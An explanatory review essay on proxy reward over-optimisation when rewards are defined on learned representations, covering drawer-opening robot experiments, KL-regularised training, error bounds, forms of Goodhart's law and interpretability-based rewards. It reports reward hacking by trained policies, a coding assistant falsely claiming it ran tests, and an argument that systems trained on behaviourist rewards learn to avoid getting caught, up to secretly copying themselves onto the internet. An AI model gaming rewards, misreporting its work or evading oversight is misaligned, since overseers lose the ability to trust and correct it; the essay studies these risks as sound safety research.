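# Defining Rewards in Learned Representations to Limit Proxy Over-optimisation

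## Rewards, proxies and learned representations

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function gives the action a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In a board game, the rules determine the score. For most other tasks, the designers have to write or learn a formula that stands in for what they want. Training then favours whatever behaviour scores highest under that formula, whether or not the designers intended it.

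Such a formula can work directly on raw data, such as camera pixels or a chatbot's text, or on the list of numbers that a neural network produces from that data. Those numbers often track things that people care about but no sensor measures, which makes them attractive for defining a reward. It is much less settled whether they also make the reward harder to exploit.

### A robot, a camera and a drawer

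In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to follow the instruction "open the middle drawer". The cabinet also has an upper drawer, which starts partly open.

The policy is the rule that turns camera images into arm movements. Formally, a policy π assigns a probability to each possible action in each state s, where a state describes the situation at one moment. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over one complete run, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

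The true objective, meaning what the designers want, is an open middle drawer. In simulation they can check this exactly by measuring whether the drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An ordinary kitchen doesn't provide that measurement, so Luo and colleagues also trained with a substitute, called a proxy reward. They used Robometer, a published reward model that takes eight camera frames and the instruction and returns a probability that the robot has done the task.

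Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and failed by pulling the upper drawer further open in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own measurement raised successes by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged (up 1.6, with an error margin of 3.6). The pattern also appeared on a physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after Robometer training.

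Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all runs. Most failed runs accomplish very little and score near the bottom, so opening the wrong drawer greatly improves the proxy score.

Results were worse in a second set-up, where Luo and colleagues froze the network that generates the movements and trained only a small selector that picks one of 24 fixed noise inputs for it. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.39 to 0.81, while successes fell from 11 to 2 out of 32 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 4 to 28. This is over-optimisation, which means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true objective stops improving or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The first experiment doesn't strictly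 qualify as over-optimisation because successes were still rising, but the success rate alone would not have shown the damage.

To say how hard a training run has pushed on a proxy, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π₀, normally the policy before training:

KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))],

where τ is a complete run and the average is over runs of the new policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the new policy favours runs that the old one seldom produced. Suppose training did nothing except confine the policy to the wrong-drawer runs that made up 14.1% of its earlier behaviour. The divergence would be log(1/0.141), or about 2. That is not a large number for a policy that now fails every time.

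Many training methods penalise this movement by maximising E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where r is the proxy's score for a run and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under that objective multiplies each run's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. When β is large, optimisation pressure is mild, and a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all runs. Wrong-drawer failures then become more frequent, because they average 0.61 against 0.32 for all runs.

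### What an encoder supplies

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an image, video or text into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors are the representation, also called "embeddings" or "latents". A latent reward is a reward computed from those vectors.

Most useful encoders are trained on a different, much larger task. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes several that roboticists reuse. CLIP learned by matching images to their captions. R3M learned from videos of people, using both the order of events and the accompanying language. DINOv2 learned from images alone and retains finer spatial detail.

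To match photographs of open and closed drawers to the right captions, an encoder has to produce different vectors for the two, which is a reason to expect its representations to carry a concept like "the drawer is open". *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that learning the distribution of its data encourages a model to represent the hidden variables that generated the data. Researchers test for a particular concept with a probe, a small classifier fitted on the network's internal activations. Because the probe is so simple, if it can recover the concept on new examples, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. The paper also cites earlier findings that language models can track a concept internally but fail to state it correctly when asked.

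However, the argument applies only to distinctions that helped with the original task. Far more captions mention an open drawer than specify which of three drawers is open. Robometer has the same weakness even though it is built on a pretrained vision-language model. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to runs that had opened the middle one.

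Two faults could cause this. The encoder might give both situations nearly the same vector (a collision), in which case no reward computed from the vector can separate them and a different encoder is needed. Or the vectors might differ but the reward might put no weight on the difference, in which case better training labels might be enough.

### The drawer scored three ways

The crudest option is to photograph the cabinet with its middle drawer open and reward the robot for making its camera image match the photograph pixel by pixel. *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) calls rewards based purely on pixel error "meaningless". *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots the pixel distance along a successful run of a simple navigation task. The distance stayed flat and noisy until the agent arrived, so it gave no guidance on the way, and it never reached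 zero afterwards because no two images matched exactly. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (Sermanet, Xu and Levine, 2016) adds that a target image doesn't show which parts of it matter, so a robot learning to open a door may end up matching the door's colour under a particular shadow.

The second option is to write the reward on features that a person has chosen, here positions. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this for DrawerWorld, a simulated drawer benchmark:

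R = −‖h − p‖ + c₁·exp(−‖p − g‖²/c₂),

where h is the position of the gripper, p that of the object and g the goal. The first term draws the gripper towards the drawer. The second counts only once the gripper is within a small threshold distance, and it pays for bringing the drawer to its goal. (The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign; taken literally, that version would pay more the further the drawer was from where it should be.) A reward like this sits very close to the true objective. The price is that someone has to know p. A simulator provides it for nothing, while a real robot may need extra sensors, and for a goal such as "this answer is honest" there is no position to measure.

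Third, the designers can compute the reward from embeddings. They pass the camera frame through an image encoder and the words "open the middle drawer" through a matching text encoder, then use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward. Luo and colleagues included a reward of this type based on LIV, an image-language model made for robotics. This type of reward needs no position sensor or goal photograph, and a new task requires only a new sentence.

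However, nobody has decided what the cosine weighs. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) notes that cosine distance to a goal image puts a large weight on the robot's own position as well as the object's, so an arm in the right pose beside a shut drawer could score well. On a second task, stacking a red cube and leaving a blue one alone, Luo and colleagues trained four policies with LIV as the reward. The cosine rose and successes fell for all four, in one case from 20 to 6 out of 64. Policies trained on the real outcome learned the task, with one succeeding 63 times out of 64, but their cosine fell.

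### From hand-chosen features to activations

Defining rewards on features predates deep learning. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an expert's unknown reward has the form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features and w holds their weights. In their driving example, the features included whether the car had just hit another and whether it was in the middle lane. Expected return is then the weighted sum of the features' expected discounted totals. If a policy matches the expert's totals to within ε, its expected return is within ε of the expert's for any w of length at most 1, so the algorithm doesn't need to recover w.

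Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the features φ capturing what the expert cares about, and it weakens in proportion to the largest omission. A person chose their features and could at least check the list for anything missing.

Sermanet and colleagues kept the linear form but replaced hand-picked features with learned ones. They took Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and, without changing its weights, fitted a linear classifier for each step of a task on about 1.45 million activations per frame. The training data were 11 to 19 short videos. A real robot learned to open a door using a reward built from these features and videos of people opening the door by hand.

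Later work used distances in purpose-built embeddings, with uneven results. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) rewarded closeness to a goal in a learned latent space, but found that distances in an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, often produced no meaningful behaviour. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) trained policies to arrange a simulated rope and measured how far the rope ended from its target. The median was 0.59 with autoencoder distance, 0.54 with pixel distance, and 0.27 with a goal classifier inferred from five images of success. The paper cautions that pixel distance would probably do less well on real photographs, and results varied widely across tasks. Still, using a learned representation did not guarantee a better result than using pixels.

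Later work used large general-purpose models. *Reward-Zero* (2026) compares CLIP embeddings of a goal description and of the camera image, which takes about 5 milliseconds per frame. Prasad and colleagues applied the idea to text instead of images, with a reward that depends on a language model's internal activations.

### Three forms of latent reward

The simplest form rewards closeness to a goal. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), where the encoders φ and ψ map the current state s and the goal g into the same latent space, and d is the distance between them. The goal can be a photograph of the open drawer or a sentence describing it.

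A designer can instead collect comparisons and fit a reward head to them. The head is a small layer that maps a representation to a number, and fitting adjusts it so that the preferred item in each pair scores higher. The comparisons may come from people or another model. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) shows a vision-language model two images and asks in which image the robot has better achieved the goal "to open the drawer". The model can also answer "unsure".

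The remaining form uses the output of a concept probe as the reward. Prasad and colleagues fitted probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model, to estimate the probability that a correction or retraction had properly dealt with a false claim. They then trained a copy of the model to produce corrections and retractions that scored well. For the drawer, Luo and colleagues similarly fitted a logistic classifier on features from the policy's own camera encoder, using 384 runs that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures.

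### Why behavioural training comes too

Behavioural training means training on what the system does, either by imitating demonstrations or by reinforcement learning on scores of its outputs. Designers almost always combine a latent reward with it, partly because the policy needs some initial ability before the reward can improve it. For example, if the task is to move a drawer and no run ever moves it, a score given at the end of each run provides no learning signal. Luo and colleagues trained their policy on demonstrations before using any reward model. This earlier stage also provides the reference policy π₀, which is needed to compute the KL penalty.

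The other reason is that a latent reward usually covers only part of what the designers want. Prasad and colleagues observe that a probe for good corrections is not trained to track anything else that matters in an answer, so they multiplied its score by two others, for legibility and for staying on topic, which a language model assigned by reading the text. *Reward-Zero* similarly adds its CLIP signal to its simulated robots' existing hand-written rewards, and reports faster learning and higher success on some tasks than with those rewards alone.

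### Equal optimisation

The question is whether defining the proxy on learned features better preserves the true objective under equal optimisation. The optimisation must be equal because a weak reward that barely changes the policy will look safer than an informative one that changes it a lot. A fair test gives both proxies the same starting policy and training budget, or compares them at the same KL divergence, and then measures the true objective with a method that neither proxy uses.

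The drawer task shows why a plain yes or no is unlikely. From a second starting policy, training against Robometer raised successes by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Training with the same optimiser against Luo and colleagues' classifier raised successes by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-drawer failures. Both rewards use learned features, so those features alone can't explain the difference. Unlike Robometer, the classifier had simulator labels for this task, including some from policies that had already been trained to exploit a reward model.

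## Why a reward on learned features might resist over-optimisation, and when it does not

Better labels probably explain much of the drawer classifier's advantage, so the case for learned features is only that they may make a limited set of labels more useful.

A reward on learned features might resist over-optimisation partly because it can have fewer weights to fit. A camera frame of 200 by 200 pixels in three colours contains 120,000 numbers. If a designer fits a linear reward to those numbers using 384 labelled runs, as many as the drawer classifier had, infinitely many settings of the 120,000 weights will fit the labels equally well. Those settings give different rewards in situations outside the labelled set, which the policy may reach during training. With 50 features in place of the pixels, the labels would rule out most of the wrong settings. But this advantage comes from having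 few features, and a learned representation can be larger than the image, as it was in Sermanet and colleagues' door-opening task.

Learned features may also capture the variables that human values depend on. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that these variables are highly abstract, whereas the rewards that designers can easily write are shallow functions of sensor readings. A reward on a network's internal features can refer to any hidden variables the network has learned to represent. The essay relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture that the world largely determines which concepts are efficient, so different learners converge on similar ones. If this is true, an encoder's features should often match concepts that people already use.

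Finally, learned features can extend a reward to situations that nobody labelled. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of an animal that should avoid spiders. Evolution can build in a penalty for seeing a big spider, but not a detector for a spider that is nearby and out of sight. If the penalty depends only on the image, the animal feels better as soon as it shuts its eyes. The penalty continues if it instead responds to a learned concept that both situations activate. Byrnes calls this "generalization upstream of the reward signals". It can also go wrong, because an encoder that treats a visible and a hidden spider alike may also treat alike two drawers that the reward should distinguish.

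### A bound on the loss

A short derivation shows what the features have to deliver. Write the true reward as

R(s) = w*·φ(s) + ε(s),

where φ(s) is the encoder's vector for state s and w* holds the weights that fit the true reward best. The residual ε(s) is whatever no weighting of these features can capture. The proxy is ŵ·φ(s), with weights ŵ that the designer chose or fitted.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a linear form isn't restrictive in itself, because the true reward could be one of the features. Everything depends on which features the encoder supplies. As in Abbeel and Ng's work, a linear reward gives a return that is linear in the features' expected discounted totals. Write ψ(π) for the vector of those totals under policy π. The proxy return is then Ĵ(π) = ŵ·ψ(π), and the true return J(π) differs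 from it by

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = (w* − ŵ)·ψ(π) + E[ε(s₀) + γε(s₁) + γ²ε(s₂) + …].

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). If no reachable state has a feature vector longer than φ_max or a residual larger than ε_max, the two returns can differ by at most

B = (‖w* − ŵ‖·φ_max + ε_max)/(1 − γ).

Now compare π*, the best policy under the true reward, with π̂, the best policy under the proxy. Scoring π* by the proxy instead of the true reward lowers its return by at most B. Replacing π* with π̂ can't lower the proxy return, because π̂ maximises it. Scoring π̂ by the true reward again lowers the figure by at most B. Therefore

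J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2B.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. If the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01 in any state, the policy that maximises it has a true return at most 2 below the optimum. If the error can reach 0.5, the bound grows to 100, which every policy already satisfies.

The two terms roughly correspond to the two possible faults in Robometer. Better labels shrink the weight error ‖w* − ŵ‖, but reducing the residual requires a different encoder or a reward that isn't linear in the features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) notes that a related error bound for reusing policies on new tasks also grows with the distance between the true reward and its best linear approximation.

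Both φ_max and ε_max are also maxima over every state the policy can reach, while the labels usually come from states that an earlier policy reached. The residual might average 0.01 on labelled runs but be close to 1 in states that no earlier policy visited. Training on the proxy does not discourage the policy from visiting those states, and strongly encourages it to if the proxy scores them highly. We can therefore infer little about the bound from a low error on held-out examples.

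The same inequality applies to a reward on raw data. A large enough network that takes pixels as input can represent almost any reward, so its residual could in principle be zero, but it can still learn the wrong reward from a finite set of labels. Using a small encoder reduces some of this fitting error but adds residual. Whether this helps overall depends on how much of the true objective the features omit.

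A further assumption is that actions have the same effects in training and in use. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for policies reused across tasks. Its bound has extra terms that grow with the mismatch between the transition probabilities in training and in use, and are zero when they match. A robot trained in simulation and then moved to a real kitchen would face an additional loss of this kind.

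### Leaving a feature out

Suppose a system divides a budget of 3 among three things that people care about, in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃, and that the true value is

√x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃.

The square roots mean that each extra unit of the same thing adds less. The best split is (1, 1, 1), with a value of 3.

A proxy that omits x₃ is √x₁ + √x₂. Maximising it moves the whole budget to x₁ and x₂, giving (1.5, 1.5, 0). The proxy score rises from 2 to 2.45, while the true value falls from 3 to 2.45.

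If a proxy keeps all three features but weights them 1.1, 1 and 0.9, the split that maximises it is proportional to the squares of the weights, or about (1.20, 0.99, 0.80). The true value of this split is 2.99, a loss of 0.01. Doubling the errors, to weights of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, raises the loss to 0.04. Halving the weight on x₃ while leaving the others at 1 gives a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.55 for omitting x₃.

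With the square roots as the features, the bound on the loss for the first set of wrong weights is 0.49, which is very loose. Small weight errors move the system a short distance from the best split, and the true value is nearly flat there. This flatness does not limit the loss when a feature is omitted, because the proxy never falls as the system takes more from that feature.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, a person's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world, a resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and the proxy includes only some of them. If optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could increase the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to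 raise an included one.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Utility is the sum of the attributes, so the best state sets each to 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, optimising a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement leads to about 7.1 of each, none of the other two, and a total utility of 14.1. When optimisation starts from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, utility first rises and later falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes as the proxy.

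In these examples, the damage is limited because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the damage has no limit. Loosely, their condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Diminishing returns in every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

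For a latent reward, this implies that breadth matters more than precise weights. An encoder that supplies 50 relevant features leaves fewer things for the policy to sacrifice than a hand-written reward on three. It doesn't escape the theorem, since leaving out one attribute is enough. The theorem concerns unlimited optimisation, however, and real training runs stop. NeurIPS (2020), in its meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, welcomed the formalisation but recorded reviewers' doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. (NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference, and the meta-review summarises its referees' opinions.)

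Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to prevent over-optimisation when a proxy omits attributes people care about. If the system holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed the omitted attributes. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy so that it contains the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision.

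### Why the true return turns down

Omission explains where optimisation ends up, but not why the true return so often improves first. In the earlier example with a budget of 3 and the proxy √x₁ + √x₂, suppose the system starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with half the budget unused and a true value of 2.12. Raising x₁ and x₂ to 1.25 each uses the rest of the budget and increases the true value to 2.94. The constraint now binds, so the proxy can rise further only by taking from x₃, and the true value starts to decline, reaching 2.45 when x₃ is 0.

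*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) finds the same mechanism in reinforcement learning generally. The paper describes each policy by its occupancy measure, a list giving the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take each action in each state. A reward is also a list with one number per state and action, and the policy's expected return is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Training then amounts to moving the occupancy measure through this solid in the direction of the reward.

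The true reward and the proxy are two arrows at some angle to each other, measured after removing components that no policy can affect. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically. If it is below 90 degrees and training starts in the interior of the solid, moving along the proxy arrow also raises the true return. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and must then move along it. The true return can start falling there only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. This second angle shrinks as training reaches further faces, so a fall becomes more likely. A proxy at a smaller angle to the true reward can therefore be optimised further before the true return falls.

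The true value in the budget example also depends on an angle. For any weights on the three square roots, the split that maximises the weighted sum has a true value of 3·cos θ, where θ is the angle between those weights and (1, 1, 1). θ is about 5 degrees for the weights 1.1, 1 and 0.9, and about 35 degrees when x₃ is omitted.

To find out how common the downturn is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 states. They created proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, then trained at increasing optimisation pressure. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, out of 30,400 data points. That figure depends on how they sampled rewards and environments, so it does not estimate how often the downturn occurs in robots or chatbots. The results show that the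 effect doesn't require unusual conditions, but that most of these imperfect proxies never caused a drop.

The geometry also suggests when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, training is safe as long as each unit of movement through the solid raises the proxy return by at least sin θ times the length of the proxy arrow. Once progress is slower than this, the return under some true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall. Stopping there prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also gave up between about 10% of the true reward, on average in the random environments, and about 44%, in a grid with a cliff edge. These losses occur because the rule guards against the worst reward within the angle, and the actual reward is usually less adverse.

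If a learned representation brings the proxy closer to the true reward, on this account drops in true reward should become rarer and early stopping should sacrifice less of it. Karwowski and colleagues didn't test learned features, so this is an inference. Early stopping also requires a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and if the bound is wrong the protection can fail completely. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of training data. But the angle is computed over all states and actions, including those the labels never covered, so a proxy can agree with the true reward on every labelled run and still be at a wide angle to it.

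### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Both papers cite David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. Each form has an imperfect counterpart in latent rewards.

In the regressional form, a measured score equals the true value plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for favourable errors. If value and error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, the true value behind a high score is on average half that score. The true value still rises with the score, so this effect alone is harmless, although the results tend to fall short of what the score suggests. Noisy labels have this effect, and so do collisions, in which two situations share the same vector. If their true values differ by Δ, the reward must misjudge at least one of them by Δ/2 or more. Designers can test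 for such pairs before training. Collisions become more dangerous when the policy can choose which situation to bring about and the worse one is easier to reach, as in the drawer task, where the wrong drawer was already partly open.

The extremal form arises because a relationship that holds for ordinary cases may fail at extreme ones. Karwowski and colleagues note that optimising a policy against a learned reward shifts the distribution of the reward's inputs. With a latent reward, both the encoder and the reward head may then be far from their training data. A linear head makes this worse, since doubling a feature doubles its contribution to the score even when no labelled example came near that value. Scaling every vector to length 1 caps φ_max, but it doesn't make the encoder's output meaningful for an image unlike any it has processed.

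The causal form concerns features that accompany the goal without producing it, or that help to produce it without being valuable themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which even a small weight on such a feature leads to the worst possible policy, unlike in the budget example, where a small weight does little damage. The environment has a neutral state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal state worth a large amount M. The agent has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, then returns to the neutral state and waits there a long time.

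Suppose M is 100 and the agent can reach the goal about once in 1,000 steps, for an average of roughly 0.1 per step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except that it assigns M/20, or 5, to the intermediate state, because people associate that state with success. The agent can then stay in that state and collect a proxy reward of 5 per step, while the true reward is −1 per step. The return-gap bound still holds, but it is useless here because the error of 6 is far larger than the average reward the agent could earn by reaching the goal. Geometrically, the set of achievable policies is so flat that a slight change in the direction of the reward vector changes which corner is best.

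Fitting a reward to human choices tends to create this error of treating means as ends. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that treats the choice as a matter of taste will infer that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a short clip partly by what they expect to follow it, while the standard fitting method assumes that they judge only its contents. When people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant, so it treats means entirely as ends. Better features don't remove this problem, since a representation that cleanly encodes "the gripper is on the handle" makes it easy to reward holding the handle forever. However, the severe result is a theorem about one three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues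 expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real settings.

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, something under pressure from the measure changes what the measure tracks. This can happen when a model's concepts shift as it learns. If the encoder is part of the network being trained, each update changes φ, while the weights ŵ still correspond to the old features. Some of this drift is just a by-product of learning the task. But if an update raises the score by altering the features without changing behaviour, training will reinforce that update too. Freezing the encoder prevents the drift, but the policy can still find inputs that the frozen encoder represents incorrectly. Manheim and Garrabrant define the adversarial form as involving another agent with its own goals, so the label fits best when the policy has learned how its reward works.

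### Rewards that read thoughts

Identical outputs can also hide differences in what a model did. A coding assistant can write "I ran the tests" whether or not it ran them. If the overseer has no other evidence, the honest report and the lie receive the same reward.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world. Such a reward can penalise a lie only when somebody detects it, so a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught. Training therefore reinforces any lie that helps and goes undetected. Byrnes concludes that the system will learn to avoid getting caught, first in small and deniable ways, and that this tendency will generalise to something like secretly copying itself onto the internet when it has the chance. His argument is about future systems that learn by reinforcement roughly as he thinks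 brains do. He expects it to apply to language models too, if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating text.

Byrnes draws his evidence that another kind of reward is possible from people. He says he would refuse to trade a planet of happy aliens for a bubble tea for his spouse, even with a guarantee that nobody would ever find out. He attributes this to innate social drives that respond to thoughts as well as events. Imagining a friend's approval immediately gives a person a little of the reward of receiving it, and realising that an earlier remark was a compliment is rewarding although nothing outside has changed. He thinks the brain does this through a crude form of interpretability, reading its own learned concepts and feeding the result into the reward. This is a hypothesis about neuroscience, and Byrnes says he doesn't have all the answers.

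Most latent rewards are still behaviourist in his sense. When an image encoder scores camera frames, the score depends only on what the camera shows, however abstract the encoder's features are. Likewise, when a probe on a separate, frozen language model scores the policy's text, the score depends only on that text. A reward avoids the argument only if it is computed from the internal state of the system being trained, and training then puts optimisation pressure on the system's thoughts too.

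Byrnes also distinguishes the reward from what the system ends up wanting. Many people avoid an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would score highly, because they have already learned to see addiction as bad. An artificial system's learned values can differ from its reward in the same way, so even a flawless latent reward would not settle what the system wants in situations unlike its training. Stopping the updates early may prevent the system from learning to exploit errors in the reward, but Byrnes thinks a single global stopping time is too crude and that selective limits have their own problems.

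### Goals inside a world model

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* goes further and proposes defining the target in the concepts of a system's world model, the part that represents and predicts its surroundings. Researchers would learn to read the world model completely, discard the rest of the system, and train a new policy on that target. The target might be human values, or something narrower such as doing what an instruction was meant to achieve. The essay argues that a world model should be easier to decipher than plans or motives, because many other parts of the system have to draw on it and it should therefore store its contents in a consistent format.

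The essay acknowledges evidence against this from current language models. Researchers edited one model's record of the Eiffel Tower so that it placed the tower in Rome. The model gave the new location when asked about the tower, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. A system with a single store of facts about Rome would have mentioned it. The essay proposes that unified world models either already exist undetected or will form only in more capable systems. It supports this with theoretical arguments but no demonstration.

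*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) describes a more automated way to find the goal. Engineers train a world model only to predict observations, then search inside it for the part that represents a particular person. From how that person acts or would act, they infer a utility function, which assigns values to sequences of the model's latent states. The inference favours simple functions that score the person's behaviour above most randomly chosen policies. A separate search module then chooses actions that the utility function scores highly. The inferred values should improve as the world model does, so a change in the model's concepts would prompt a new estimate instead of leaving a fixed reward tied to the old concepts.

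Its proposers tried this only on a very small example and listed many difficulties. They didn't know how to locate a person, or even a distinct computation, inside a neural network. The search might pick out a chess program or a thermometer instead, since both have simpler goals than people do. A person's behaviour might not fit any utility function they would endorse. By the end of the project, one of the proposers thought the main problem was the chance that a learned component would acquire goals of its own.

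All these proposals, including Byrnes's, face two objections. The first is that they need extremely good interpretability, because any error in reading a concept becomes part of the residual ε. A simpler target would reduce this demand somewhat, since "following the instruction" may be easier to locate than "human values". The second is that the specification must survive adversarial optimisation. A reading that is right for nearly every thought the system has today may still be wrong for one plan in a million, and a search through millions of plans for the highest score is likely to find that plan.

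## Choosing and checking a representation

Some errors in a representation appear only under heavy optimisation, but a designer can find many others before training starts. To find them, the designer needs some idea of what the representation should contain.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, propose a definition. They assume that a person judging a robot attends to a few features φ_H, such as the angle of a mug or its distance from a laptop. They score the robot's representation φ_R by

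−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R),

where the sum runs over situations, F is a matrix, and dim is the number of entries in the vector. The first term measures how well a linear map can recover the person's features. They require a linear map because a more flexible one could need far more labels. The second term penalises size, since every irrelevant feature is something a reward could latch onto by accident. However, omitting a feature can do much more damage than weighting it badly, so a designer who expects heavy optimisation should probably keep λ small.

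### What different encoders keep

An encoder keeps whatever reduced its training loss, and it can lose anything else at no cost.

| Training objective | Tends to keep | Can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Matching images to captions (CLIP) | Objects and events that captions mention | Exact positions; which of several similar objects |
| Self-supervised vision (DINOv2) | Shapes and spatial detail | Differences that resemble its training distortions, such as colour shifts |
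| Order of events or time to a goal in video (R3M and value-based methods) | Progress through a task | Conditions unrelated to progress, such as an area to avoid |
| Predicting the next token of text | Topic, style and facts that affect the continuation | Distinctions that rarely change the following words |
| Predicting the next state from an action | Whatever constrains movement | Labels and colours that don't affect movement |
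| Recovering the action from the states before and after | The robot's body and what it moves | Objects that the robot should leave alone |
| Human similarity judgements | Features that people used when comparing | Features that they overlooked or that never varied |

These entries are mostly inferences from the objectives, and model size also matters within a family such as CLIP. Bobu and colleagues reviewed over 100 robotics papers and found only a few that measured how closely a representation matched a person's. In one of these, features that people had taught individually gave a third of the error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. In another, embeddings learned without human input did better than raw observations only when they separated the relevant features well, and significantly worse otherwise.

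In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the weakness of temporal training. A simulated robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. They fine-tuned an image network on 500 demonstrations by aligning corresponding moments in different videos, then rewarded closeness to a goal image. Both this reward and an ordinary preference reward fitted to 150 ranked triplets of videos gave high scores to some behaviour that the simulated user disliked.

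Their own method used the same 150 triplets to adjust only the representation. It then matched the robot's frames to those of a preferred video and rewarded small distances between them. Policies trained this way succeeded about as often as those trained on the true reward, and on a second task they beat both alternatives. But the method also measures distance differently from the temporal baseline, so the representation may not explain all of the improvement. The "user" was a program that ranked videos by the true reward, which removes most of the noise in real feedback.

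### Learning from similarity judgements

Asking people what they prefer mixes two questions: which features matter, and how much each matters for the current task. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, try to isolate the first by showing a person three robot movements and asking which two are most alike. They then train the encoder to minimise

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

where A and P are the similar pair, N is the odd one out, and d is the squared distance between embeddings. The loss reaches zero once N is further from A than P is by at least the margin α. A second copy of the loss swaps A and P. Two movements can follow very different paths and still end up close together if both keep the cup upright and away from the laptop.

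In simulation, each arm movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, and a simulated person judged similarity by four features, including the cup's tilt and its distance from a laptop. After 1,000 queries, a linear readout recovered those features better from the embedding trained on these judgements than from an autoencoder, a random network or networks pretrained on preferences. With only 100 queries, rewards built on the embedding performed at chance. Random networks often did better than preference-trained ones. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to preference training picking up features that merely correlate with the answers.

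They also collected 100 similarity judgements from each of ten people. The resulting embedding was twice as predictive of the two relevant features as a random one, but it improved predictions of people's preferences much less than in simulation. The benefit was about the same for a person whose similarity judgements they had left out of training. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters had told them which two features mattered.

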